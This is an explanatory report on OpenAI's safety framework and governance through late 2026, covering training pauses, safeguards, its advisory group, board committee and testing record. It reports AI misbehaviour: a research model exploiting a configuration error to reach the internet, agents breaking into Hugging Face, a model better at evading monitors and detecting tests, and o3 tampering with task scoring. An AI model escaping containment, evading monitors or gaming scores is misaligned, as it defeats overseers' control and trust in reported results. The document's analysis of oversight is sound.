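### The second pause and the new guidelines

Three weeks after restarting the large run, OpenAI stopped again because its monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

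OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening the isolation, but it still had a hole. The monitoring worked, and OpenAI responded with a pause that seems to have been broader than the one after the Hugging Face incident. The halt rule had no obvious part in this decision, since OpenAI had already specified its safeguards for Critical models.

During the second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in model training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators and companies use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI now believed it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

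This would fix a serious weakness in the 2025 framework, which requires a Safeguards Report before OpenAI releases a High model but usually requires much less before training continues. OpenAI would have to explain why a training run was safe while it could still stop the run. However, OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, because models change in unexpected ways as they become more capable. The guidelines were best practices, and OpenAI was still developing a framework to formalize them.

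OpenAI described its approach more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divided a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Research models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its models try to break out of their isolated environments. OpenAI had also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

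OpenAI had also made its response to an escape much faster. In August, staff might have taken half an hour just to decide what to do about an alert. EconoTimes reported that if a research model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A tool called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and frontier research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable.

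### GPT-6.2 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. Both were better at hacking than any model it had released before. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's finding that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, which led it to adjust how the models refused high-risk requests. He also quoted its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

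GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz thought similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because he expected such tests to become more misleading over time. He saw no plan to fix the decline in monitoring and expected monitoring to soon have little value where it mattered. He accepted that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

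His concern about monitoring is well founded, since two releases in a row had made the models harder to monitor. It matters more because OpenAI has already used the framework's strongest response to dangerous hacking ability, a mandatory halt. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, and there is no level above Critical, so a future model could be many times better at hacking than Astra without triggering another mandatory halt. OpenAI would still have to judge its safeguards sufficient during development and before release, but it has published no pass mark for that judgment.

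A rewritten framework could fix this by setting further thresholds, or by stating how well safeguards must work as models improve. In August, OpenAI said the revision would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and take better account of what future models can do and where they run. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had any Critical models, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a new version, and it has released three Critical models under the existing one.

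## Who assesses the models and advises on release inside OpenAI?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership then decided to release the model. The group judges evidence that other staff produce. In 2023, OpenAI gave most of the work of producing that evidence to a team called Preparedness. Since August 2026, OpenAI and the Financial Times have disagreed about whether the team still exists.

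### How the advisory group works

The 2025 framework describes the Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The company's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them.

Long before a release, the group reviews and approves the threat models, OpenAI's accounts of how each dangerous ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI uses them to decide what to test for and where to set its thresholds, so a route to harm that is missing from them may have no test or safeguard. The group also reviews research on capabilities that OpenAI doesn't yet track, recommends investments for future models and considers proposed changes to the framework. When a model is ready, the group judges its capability and, if necessary, its safeguards.

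The chair makes the group's final decisions, so the group's recommendation could be one person's view. The framework sets no voting rule or minimum size for the group, and it doesn't bar members from reviewing their own teams' work. This could easily happen because OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the members as internal safety leaders. For example, the head of the team that built a biology monitor might help decide whether the monitor is good enough. That person would also know the monitor's weaknesses better than almost anyone, so it would make sense to let them give evidence but not take part in the decision.

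OpenAI appoints the group's members for one-year terms to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But members who want another term must be reappointed by the same leaders whose releases they review.

### Leadership can overrule the group or bypass it

OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision, with or without the group's advice. Both versions of the framework state that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it can't block a decision by withholding or delaying its advice.

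The filibuster sentence isn't limited to emergencies, for which the framework has a separate fast track. Leadership could use it to stop a slow review from delaying the withdrawal of a dangerous model, which makes some sense, but could also use it to release a model before the group had finished its review. A High model would still need sufficient safeguards, but leadership would judge for itself whether the model had them.

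The group's influence therefore depends largely on how awkward it is for leadership to overrule it. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it also commits to writing down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations. These records would probably show if a chief executive had ignored the group.

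That trail matters only if someone reads it and objects. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

### How the group's mandate changed

The 2025 revision gave the group more work and made its role more central, but removed some of the arrangements around it.

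| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Leadership appoints members in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints members |
| Evidence | The Preparedness team sends reports and proposals | The group receives Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, with no team named as their author |
| Threat models | No stated role | The group reviews and approves them |
| Doubt about whether a model is covered | No stated role | The group decides |
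| Emergencies | The Preparedness team can request a fast track | "We" can request one |
| Safety drills | The group calls for them, ideally at least once a year | OpenAI gives them lower priority and relies on continuous red-teaming |
| Access for other staff | Reports and decisions are visible inside the company, with redactions | Employees can request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information |

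Consulting the board about appointments was never a strong protection, and leadership may still do it. The change to staff access could matter more. Employees who could see the reports might have noticed a problem that nobody had mentioned, but now they have to ask for a summary, so they must first know that there is something to ask about.

In 2023, OpenAI wanted to use safety drills to practise its response to fast-moving emergencies, including how to test that response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Continuous red-teaming may be better at finding weak safeguards, but it doesn't test whether executives would stop a profitable release.

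The 2023 version described a pause in deployment or development as a last resort that might be necessary. The 2025 version leaves any mention of a pause out of the group's instructions, though the group could presumably still advise against any release.

### Who is in the group, and does leadership listen?

Neither version of the framework names the group's members. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had chaired the group for two months. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which safeguards were necessary. Obsolete did not name the other members.

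Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios described her as a former leader of safety teams but did not mention the advisory group. Her first term as chair would have ended in early 2026, so someone may already have replaced her.

The public evidence of the group's influence comes mainly from system cards. According to OpenAI, the group recommended treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, concluded that gpt-oss was below High even after malicious fine-tuning, and advised that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The ChatGPT Agent decision is the best sign that leadership listens to the group, because leaders accepted a burdensome precaution without definitive evidence that the model needed it.

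There seems to be no public case of leadership rejecting the group's advice. That is weak evidence that leadership never has, because OpenAI normally publishes a system card only when it releases a model. If the group advised against a release and leadership agreed, there might be no card. It is also unclear to outsiders whether the group asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, or how often it demanded changes before approving a model.

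### The Preparedness team's leaders

The team has had three heads since OpenAI announced it in October 2023.

| Period | Who led the work |
|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | No dedicated head |
| February 2026 to summer 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro |
| August 2026 | Separate leaders for each Tracked Category, reporting to the head of safety |

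Mądry took leave from a professorship at MIT to lead the team, according to KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Obsolete, citing The Information, reports that the move came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns.

A former senior employee told Obsolete that the move was particularly alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an earlier post by the same journalist, claimed that OpenAI had given Mądry's safety work to another team and "effectively deprioritized" it. It is hard to tell from outside whether the work was deprioritized. The tests continued, and OpenAI published detailed results for several models over the following months, but the team may have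 lost influence over what the company did with the results.

Candela took over in July 2024, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team's daily work. About three weeks before the 2025 framework came out, Candela left the role, after years in management, to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new framework. The company had reorganised its safety staff, bringing all governance under the advisory group and spreading preparedness work across several teams.

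OpenAI then had no dedicated head of preparedness for most of a year. During that time it introduced the 2025 framework, released gpt-oss and treated its first models as High in biology. The framework could therefore operate without a head, although Agarwal seems to have done much of what one might do. OpenAI publicly advertised for a new head in late 2025. According to TNW, Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity that same month.

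### The reorganisation of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a single leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cited a Wired report on a memo from the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job, which had included the preparedness evaluations. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head.

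Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. According to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, Chen explained that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Gizmodo found no direct evidence that the real aim was to cut safety procedures and release products faster.

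On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its responsibilities, with one person in charge of biology and another in charge of cybersecurity. According to TNW, nobody appeared to have lost their job.

OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness and that this was the only change to the team. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when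 TNW updated its story.

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that different leaders are responsible for different dangers, and that the staff who work on them no longer have a head of their own. They disagree over whether those staff still form a team. If the staff share plans, methods and a budget, OpenAI's description of them as a team is reasonable. If each leader runs the work separately inside another team, the Financial Times is right in substance. It isn't clear from OpenAI's statement which is the case.

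Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that Greg Brockman defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This suggests a bigger change than the loss of one manager, though he may have been describing the wider merger.

OpenAI says it also spread preparedness work across several teams in 2025. The 2026 arrangement looks much like a return to that structure after about six months with a dedicated head.

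### What happens to the framework without a named team

Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team had to design and run the tests, update the scorecard, forecast new dangers and look for risks that no category covered. It also sent monthly reports to the advisory group, leadership and the board. If OpenAI had disbanded the team while that version was in force, it would have had to rewrite the procedure.

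OpenAI removed that obstacle in 2025. The new version assigns the testing to "our team" and many other duties to "we", so OpenAI can reassign the work without breaking a rule. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 does mention a head of preparedness, who may propose changes to that document. Losing the post has little formal effect there, because the advisory group and other executives can propose changes too.

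The practical effect could be larger. The three leaders OpenAI mentioned in August correspond to the three Tracked Categories, but its statement did not mention anyone responsible for the Research Categories, such as sandbagging or undermining safeguards. Alignment researchers may well cover these, but a danger can also fall under more than one team. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved hacking, autonomy and a failure of containment. A cybersecurity leader might have tested the hacking thoroughly and left the rest to someone else.

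TNW's main concern was that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain and the advisory group do, but Jain is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and the group mostly reviews what others bring to it. Under the 2023 framework, some people's main job was to look for neglected dangers and argue for tracking them.

Under the new arrangement, OpenAI still warned about Astra roughly a week after the reported disbanding. But the danger was hacking, which OpenAI already tracked and tested for, so Astra is a poor test of whether the company would notice a danger it wasn't already looking for.

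### Should the testers be independent of research?

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for integration, because OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards to its own tests, and safety staff who worked more closely with researchers might have noticed the gap. Many of the newer safeguards also operate during training, so the people who build them need to understand and be able to change the training systems. A separate team that receives a finished model can do little about how OpenAI trained it.

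Separate teams can also be easy to neglect, and their independence may not get them the resources they need. OpenAI's separate Superalignment team worked on controlling AI smarter than people. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

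Leike's complaint is also an argument for independence. When one executive is responsible for both research progress and safety, that person can settle a conflict between them without anyone else hearing about it. A separate team has to take the disagreement to someone more senior, which makes it harder to hide. Testers may also find it hard to report bad news about a model that their own managers want to release.

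Chen's point about speed supports both sides, because faster releases require closer coordination but also leave testers less time and make each delay more damaging. Commercial pressure was growing too. Axios reported that Brockman was rebuilding the leadership before an expected stock market listing and wanted to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, quoted a source who described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company wasn't focused enough.

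The case for integration is most convincing for the people who build safeguards and run tests, because they need access to models and to the researchers who understand them. It is much weaker for the people who decide whether the results are good enough. OpenAI could put its testers inside research and still choose an advisory group whose members don't report to research leaders. OpenAI doesn't name the group's members in its framework, so readers can't tell from the document whether it has done this.

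## What power does OpenAI's board have over these decisions?

OpenAI's board can reverse any decision the company's leaders make under the Preparedness Framework. A board committee can also delay releases. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general that this committee could stop a release even if the framework would allow it. Neither the board nor the committee is known to have used any of these powers.

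### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI made the full board responsible for oversight. In 2025, it gave most of that oversight to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the board kept the power to reverse decisions.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | The board receives the Preparedness team's monthly report | None mentioned |
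| Documents on decisions | The board receives them "without needing to proactively ask" | The committee can require them from leadership |
| Advisory group's recommendations | The board gets a copy when they go to leadership | They go to leadership |
| Reviewing decisions | The board | The committee |
| Reversing decisions | The board | The board |
| Outside audits of test results | The board can request them | None mentioned |

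OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", the same phrase it used about the board in 2023, so this weak-sounding wording isn't new. The important change is that the board no longer has a right to receive documents automatically. The committee now has to ask for a report, and to do that it needs some idea of what might be wrong. OpenAI has said elsewhere that the committee gets regular reports on safety tests, so it may have lost little in practice, but the framework doesn't include that commitment. The change log doesn't mention the board's role.

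### How the committee became independent

The board created the committee on 28 May 2024. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including Aleksander Mądry, then head of preparedness. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. It could only make recommendations to the full board.

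After that review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee". Its new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. The announcement did not mention Altman, but Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that he was no longer a member.

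OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", and that this oversight included "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) attributed the authority to the committee alone. The 2025 framework, published two months later, doesn't mention a power to delay.

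In the September 2024 announcement, OpenAI also promised an integrated safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. OpenAI may have meant a separate document. If it meant the 2025 framework, that framework fell short of the promise, because "sufficiently minimize" is not a clearly defined criterion. Under the 2025 framework, leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework's text, though the board can reverse that decision.

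### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit business that it controlled. In October 2025, it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a public mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It also holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

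OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the restructuring after OpenAI accepted their conditions. The main terms on safety appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and most also appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

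- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The committee can require safety measures, and can halt a release even if the "applicable risk thresholds" would permit it.
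- A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds permit is valuable because OpenAI's standards are so loose. The committee can act because it finds the safeguards inadequate, without having to show that leadership broke a rule. It can do this even for a model that is already Critical and has no higher threshold to cross.

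The approval right could be even stronger than a power to halt, because a release that needs approval waits until the committee acts instead of going ahead by default. This matters a lot when the committee is a few busy people.

The California agreement doesn't settle which of these applies to an ordinary release. It describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" and cites a board resolution of 15 September 2024 for the committee's authority. That resolution is not public, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. The group considered the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but thought the committee's powers were poorly defined.

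It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a training run. It oversees model development and can require safety measures during it, but the agreement explicitly mentions halting only releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal tests, so there was no release to halt.

OpenAI has not updated the framework to match these agreements. The 2025 text still makes leadership responsible for "all final decisions". That could be compatible with the committee's approval right if leadership decides first and the committee then approves or refuses, but an employee who read only the framework would not learn that the committee could refuse.

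The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 doesn't explain the committee's new position either. OpenAI will present material updates to that document to the committee "for oversight", not for approval. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk. OpenAI doesn't say what would happen if that board and the committee disagreed about a model.

### Overlapping boards and the planned stock market listing

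The foundation is supposed to control the company, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. About a year after the agreements, *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, reported that nine of the foundation's 11 directors sat on both boards. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026.

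The California agreement had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline. The critics called this the bare minimum. OpenAI added only the one director it had to, but Christiano was a serious choice. While at OpenAI, he helped develop a central method for training language models from human feedback, and he later founded a research centre on whether models could threaten their creators. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with this kind of expertise.

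Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed and conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart. It argued that if the directors were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's right to appoint them would mean very little.

A stock market listing would add to the commercial pressure on those directors. OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In July, it named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Altman said in September that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026,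 *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

OpenAI does not appear to have changed the committee's authority in preparation for the listing. It must notify California's attorney general before making a material change.

New shareholders could still influence who runs the company. Shareholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the foundation uses its 26% to oppose a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it (66.7 out of 74). Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N stock would let the foundation control the company's board even after selling its 26%. But the foundation would then have no ordinary shares to vote against a removal, so two-thirds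 of the shares would be enough to remove a director. Shareholders can't remove Kolter or Christiano this way, because neither is a director of the company.

The foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this might bias the committee's decisions about releases. Committee members are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial gains when they decide on safety, but the foundation would spend this money on charitable work, so a director could sincerely come to believe that a faster release serves the mission.

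### What the committee has done

Little is public about the committee's work. In a September 2024 post, OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for its reasoning model o1. The same post announced the committee's independence, so the earlier committee, which included Altman and other company staff, presumably did the review. In 2025, the committee reviewed OpenAI's approach to biological risks before the company released its first High model.

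There seems to be no public account of what the committee did before the release of GPT-5. Sizov (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report for the Ukrainian website InternetUA, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. OpenAI's own account of Astra's release mentions the Safety Advisory Group's advice and leadership's decision. The committee may have formally approved Astra or just not objected.

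When Christiano joined, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in the training pauses of August and September.

### Can a power work if nobody uses it?

The committee may be effective even though it isn't known to have blocked a release. OpenAI's leaders brief it before major releases and know that it can block a release, so they have a reason to fix problems first and are unlikely to present a model they expect it to reject. Any resulting delay would look to the public like an ordinary postponement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work, for example, but there is no evidence that the committee influenced that decision.

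The threat works only if leaders believe that the committee would act and that its decision would last. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is a discouraging precedent. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Altman then returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

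Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert its authority in 2023, but the outcome supports his doubts. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, though, and would give employees and investors less reason to revolt. The committee's power to delay a model may therefore be a more credible threat than the board's power to dismiss the chief executive.

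A more serious problem is that the committee depends on the company for information. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not realistically oversee thousands of employees working on fast-changing technology by themselves. It called for full-time staff and expert consultants to make the committee "more than a rubber stamp". OpenAI has promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams, so members can check what executives tell them. But this helps only if someone at the company has noticed the problem. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had underestimated its model and was not monitoring it, so a committee relying on company reports would probably have underestimated the model too.

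Christiano's appointment gives the committee more expertise and a member who is willing to criticise the company in public. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these estimates were subjective. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, and he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took it.

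Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's influence is hard to judge that way, because a lack of vetoes could mean either that OpenAI's leaders take its concerns seriously or that they know it will always agree. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require the committee to document its reasoning at the time of each important safety decision, including releases. The attorneys general could then see what the committee asked for and whether OpenAI's leaders changed their plans in response.

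## Has OpenAI published what it promised and followed its own procedures?

OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions under the 2023 framework visible to its board and, with redactions, to its staff, but it did not promise to make them public. Outsiders therefore couldn't see whether OpenAI followed most of its procedures, and a lack of public evidence for a step doesn't show that OpenAI skipped it.

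### The promises and the public evidence

The table covers the main procedural promises from 2023 and one from 2025. "Dropped" means the 2025 framework no longer contains the promise.

| Promise | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Update the scorecard frequently | Ratings for individual models, published at release or later | Partly kept |
| Send monthly reports to the advisory group, leadership and the board | None, and OpenAI could change how often it sent them | Impossible to verify, then dropped in 2025 |
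| Repeat the tests whenever effective computing power more than doubles | System cards give results for particular versions of a model, with no schedule tied to computing power | Impossible to verify, then dropped in 2025 |
| Test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse | A result for GPT-4o on one biology task, but none for o1 or o3-mini | Partly kept, then narrowed in 2025 |
| Have independent third parties audit the tests and mitigations | Outside groups ran tests of their own, but no audit of a scorecard is public | Dropped in 2025 |
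| Give outside researchers and governments access for testing | More than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o, and two government institutes tested o3 | Kept |
| Hold safety drills, ideally at least once a year | None | Impossible to verify, then dropped in 2025 |
| Rotate the advisory group's members every year | OpenAI doesn't name the members, though the group had a fairly new chair in April 2025 | Impossible to verify |
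| Review the framework at least once a year (2025) | OpenAI announced a rewrite after 16 months | Impossible to verify |

Some of these promises were easy to keep because OpenAI had worded them loosely. Leadership could reappoint anyone to the advisory group, so the same people could have stayed for years without breaking the rule on rotation. The yearly review was due by 15 April 2026 but did not have to produce a new text, so OpenAI could have done it privately and changed nothing. By contrast, OpenAI clearly did not update the framework before one of its models reached Critical, although it had expected to.

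OpenAI's promise of audits was more demanding. Auditors would check that OpenAI reported its results accurately, either by reproducing them or by reviewing its methods. The advisory group would decide how often audits took place.

OpenAI has regularly used outside testers, but they mostly ran their own tests rather than checking OpenAI's. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and described their work as "an additional layer of validation for key risks". Pattern Labs, for example, measured o3's hacking skills but did not check whether OpenAI had run and scored its own hacking tests correctly.

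OpenAI came closest to the promised audits in the summer of 2025, a few months after it had removed the promise, when METR and others reviewed its method for testing gpt-oss. In a later post on external testing, OpenAI listed such reviews among the kinds of outside assessment it uses.

For models with High capability, the 2025 framework still commits OpenAI to regular third-party audits of its security controls and to publishing a summary of the findings. These audits cover protection against model theft, so they would not catch a mistaken capability rating.

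### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. Its sources said members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new tests for catastrophic risk to meet OpenAI's May launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of them as saying, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

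A member of the Preparedness team gave the Post a milder account, which the Sun Journal also carried. The person said that a week was enough time to complete the tests, but that the schedule had been "squeezed". The person also admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* criticizes her answer.

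These accounts mostly agree on the facts. The 2023 framework set no minimum time for testing, so testing for only a week did not by itself break a rule. But OpenAI had promised to test before, during and after training, and it is hard to see how it could have done that in one week. It did some earlier work. In a May 2024 post about its safety practices, OpenAI said it had built evaluations from weaknesses that outside experts found in earlier versions of GPT-4o. It is unclear whether it had also run the full set of catastrophic-risk tests on those versions.

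The early party invitations are more worrying than the short schedule. They suggest that OpenAI's leaders expected the model to be approved whatever the tests found. In this case they were probably right, since GPT-4o was rated only marginally Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. But if the team had found High risk that week, it would have had to cancel a launch the company was already preparing to celebrate.

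William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had also seen "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. He left before GPT-4o came out, which suggests that the problem began before that launch.

### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time again, giving some testers days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That fits the framework OpenAI published a few days later, which relies much more on automated tests.

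Automation saves time when a test already works, but it helps less when someone has to find out why a result looks wrong. OpenAI partly blamed the tool format for o3-mini's score of 0%. Testers need spare time to fix problems like this, although there is no evidence that a deadline caused this one.

The Financial Times also raised the issue of OpenAI testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test one version and release another. OpenAI answered that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the ones it released.

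According to the o3 system card, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and the final candidates for release. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, and OpenAI shared only some of its internal results. Even so, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. METR cautioned that testing a model after training lets outsiders give only limited assurances about safety, and suggested testing during development as well.

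### Adler's argument about fine-tuned models

Steven Adler led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI before he left, according to his contributor page at Lawfare. He argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that tests of an ordinary version of a model may not reveal how dangerous it could become. Further training on biology, for instance, may give it abilities that the original never showed. OpenAI was the only company that had promised to test such specialised versions, but Adler found limited evidence that it had done so.

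The Financial Times similarly reported that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI said GPT-4o could do one biology task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model. OpenAI told the newspaper that there was no agreed procedure for methods like fine-tuning, and that it was confident its own methods were the best it could do.

OpenAI did test versions trained not to refuse. This is a weaker check than testing a model trained on a dangerous field, because that training could teach the model something new, and removing refusals only reveals what it already knows.

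One reader of Adler's article objected that the most capable version of a model never exists at release, because people keep finding better tools and training methods. Someone replied that this was true, but that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

The 2025 framework mentions fine-tuning as a way of testing a model only in an example about models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was "overall happy" that it had updated the framework. "Quietly" is fair, because OpenAI's list of changes doesn't mention the change to fine-tuning.

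The narrower rule makes some sense because an attacker who can only send messages to ChatGPT can't retrain the model, and the 2025 framework counts letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that may need a new review. But someone who stole the weights could train the model as well as anyone who downloaded an open one. OpenAI decides how strongly to protect a model's weights based partly on how dangerous the model is, and tests that leave out fine-tuning may underestimate what a thief could do with it.

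### What OpenAI must publish about a "major deployment"

The 2025 framework added a commitment to publish results, which the 2023 version lacked. For each "major deployment", OpenAI must publish what it tested, what it found, why it went ahead and any other decisive information. For a model above the High threshold, it must also describe its safeguards.

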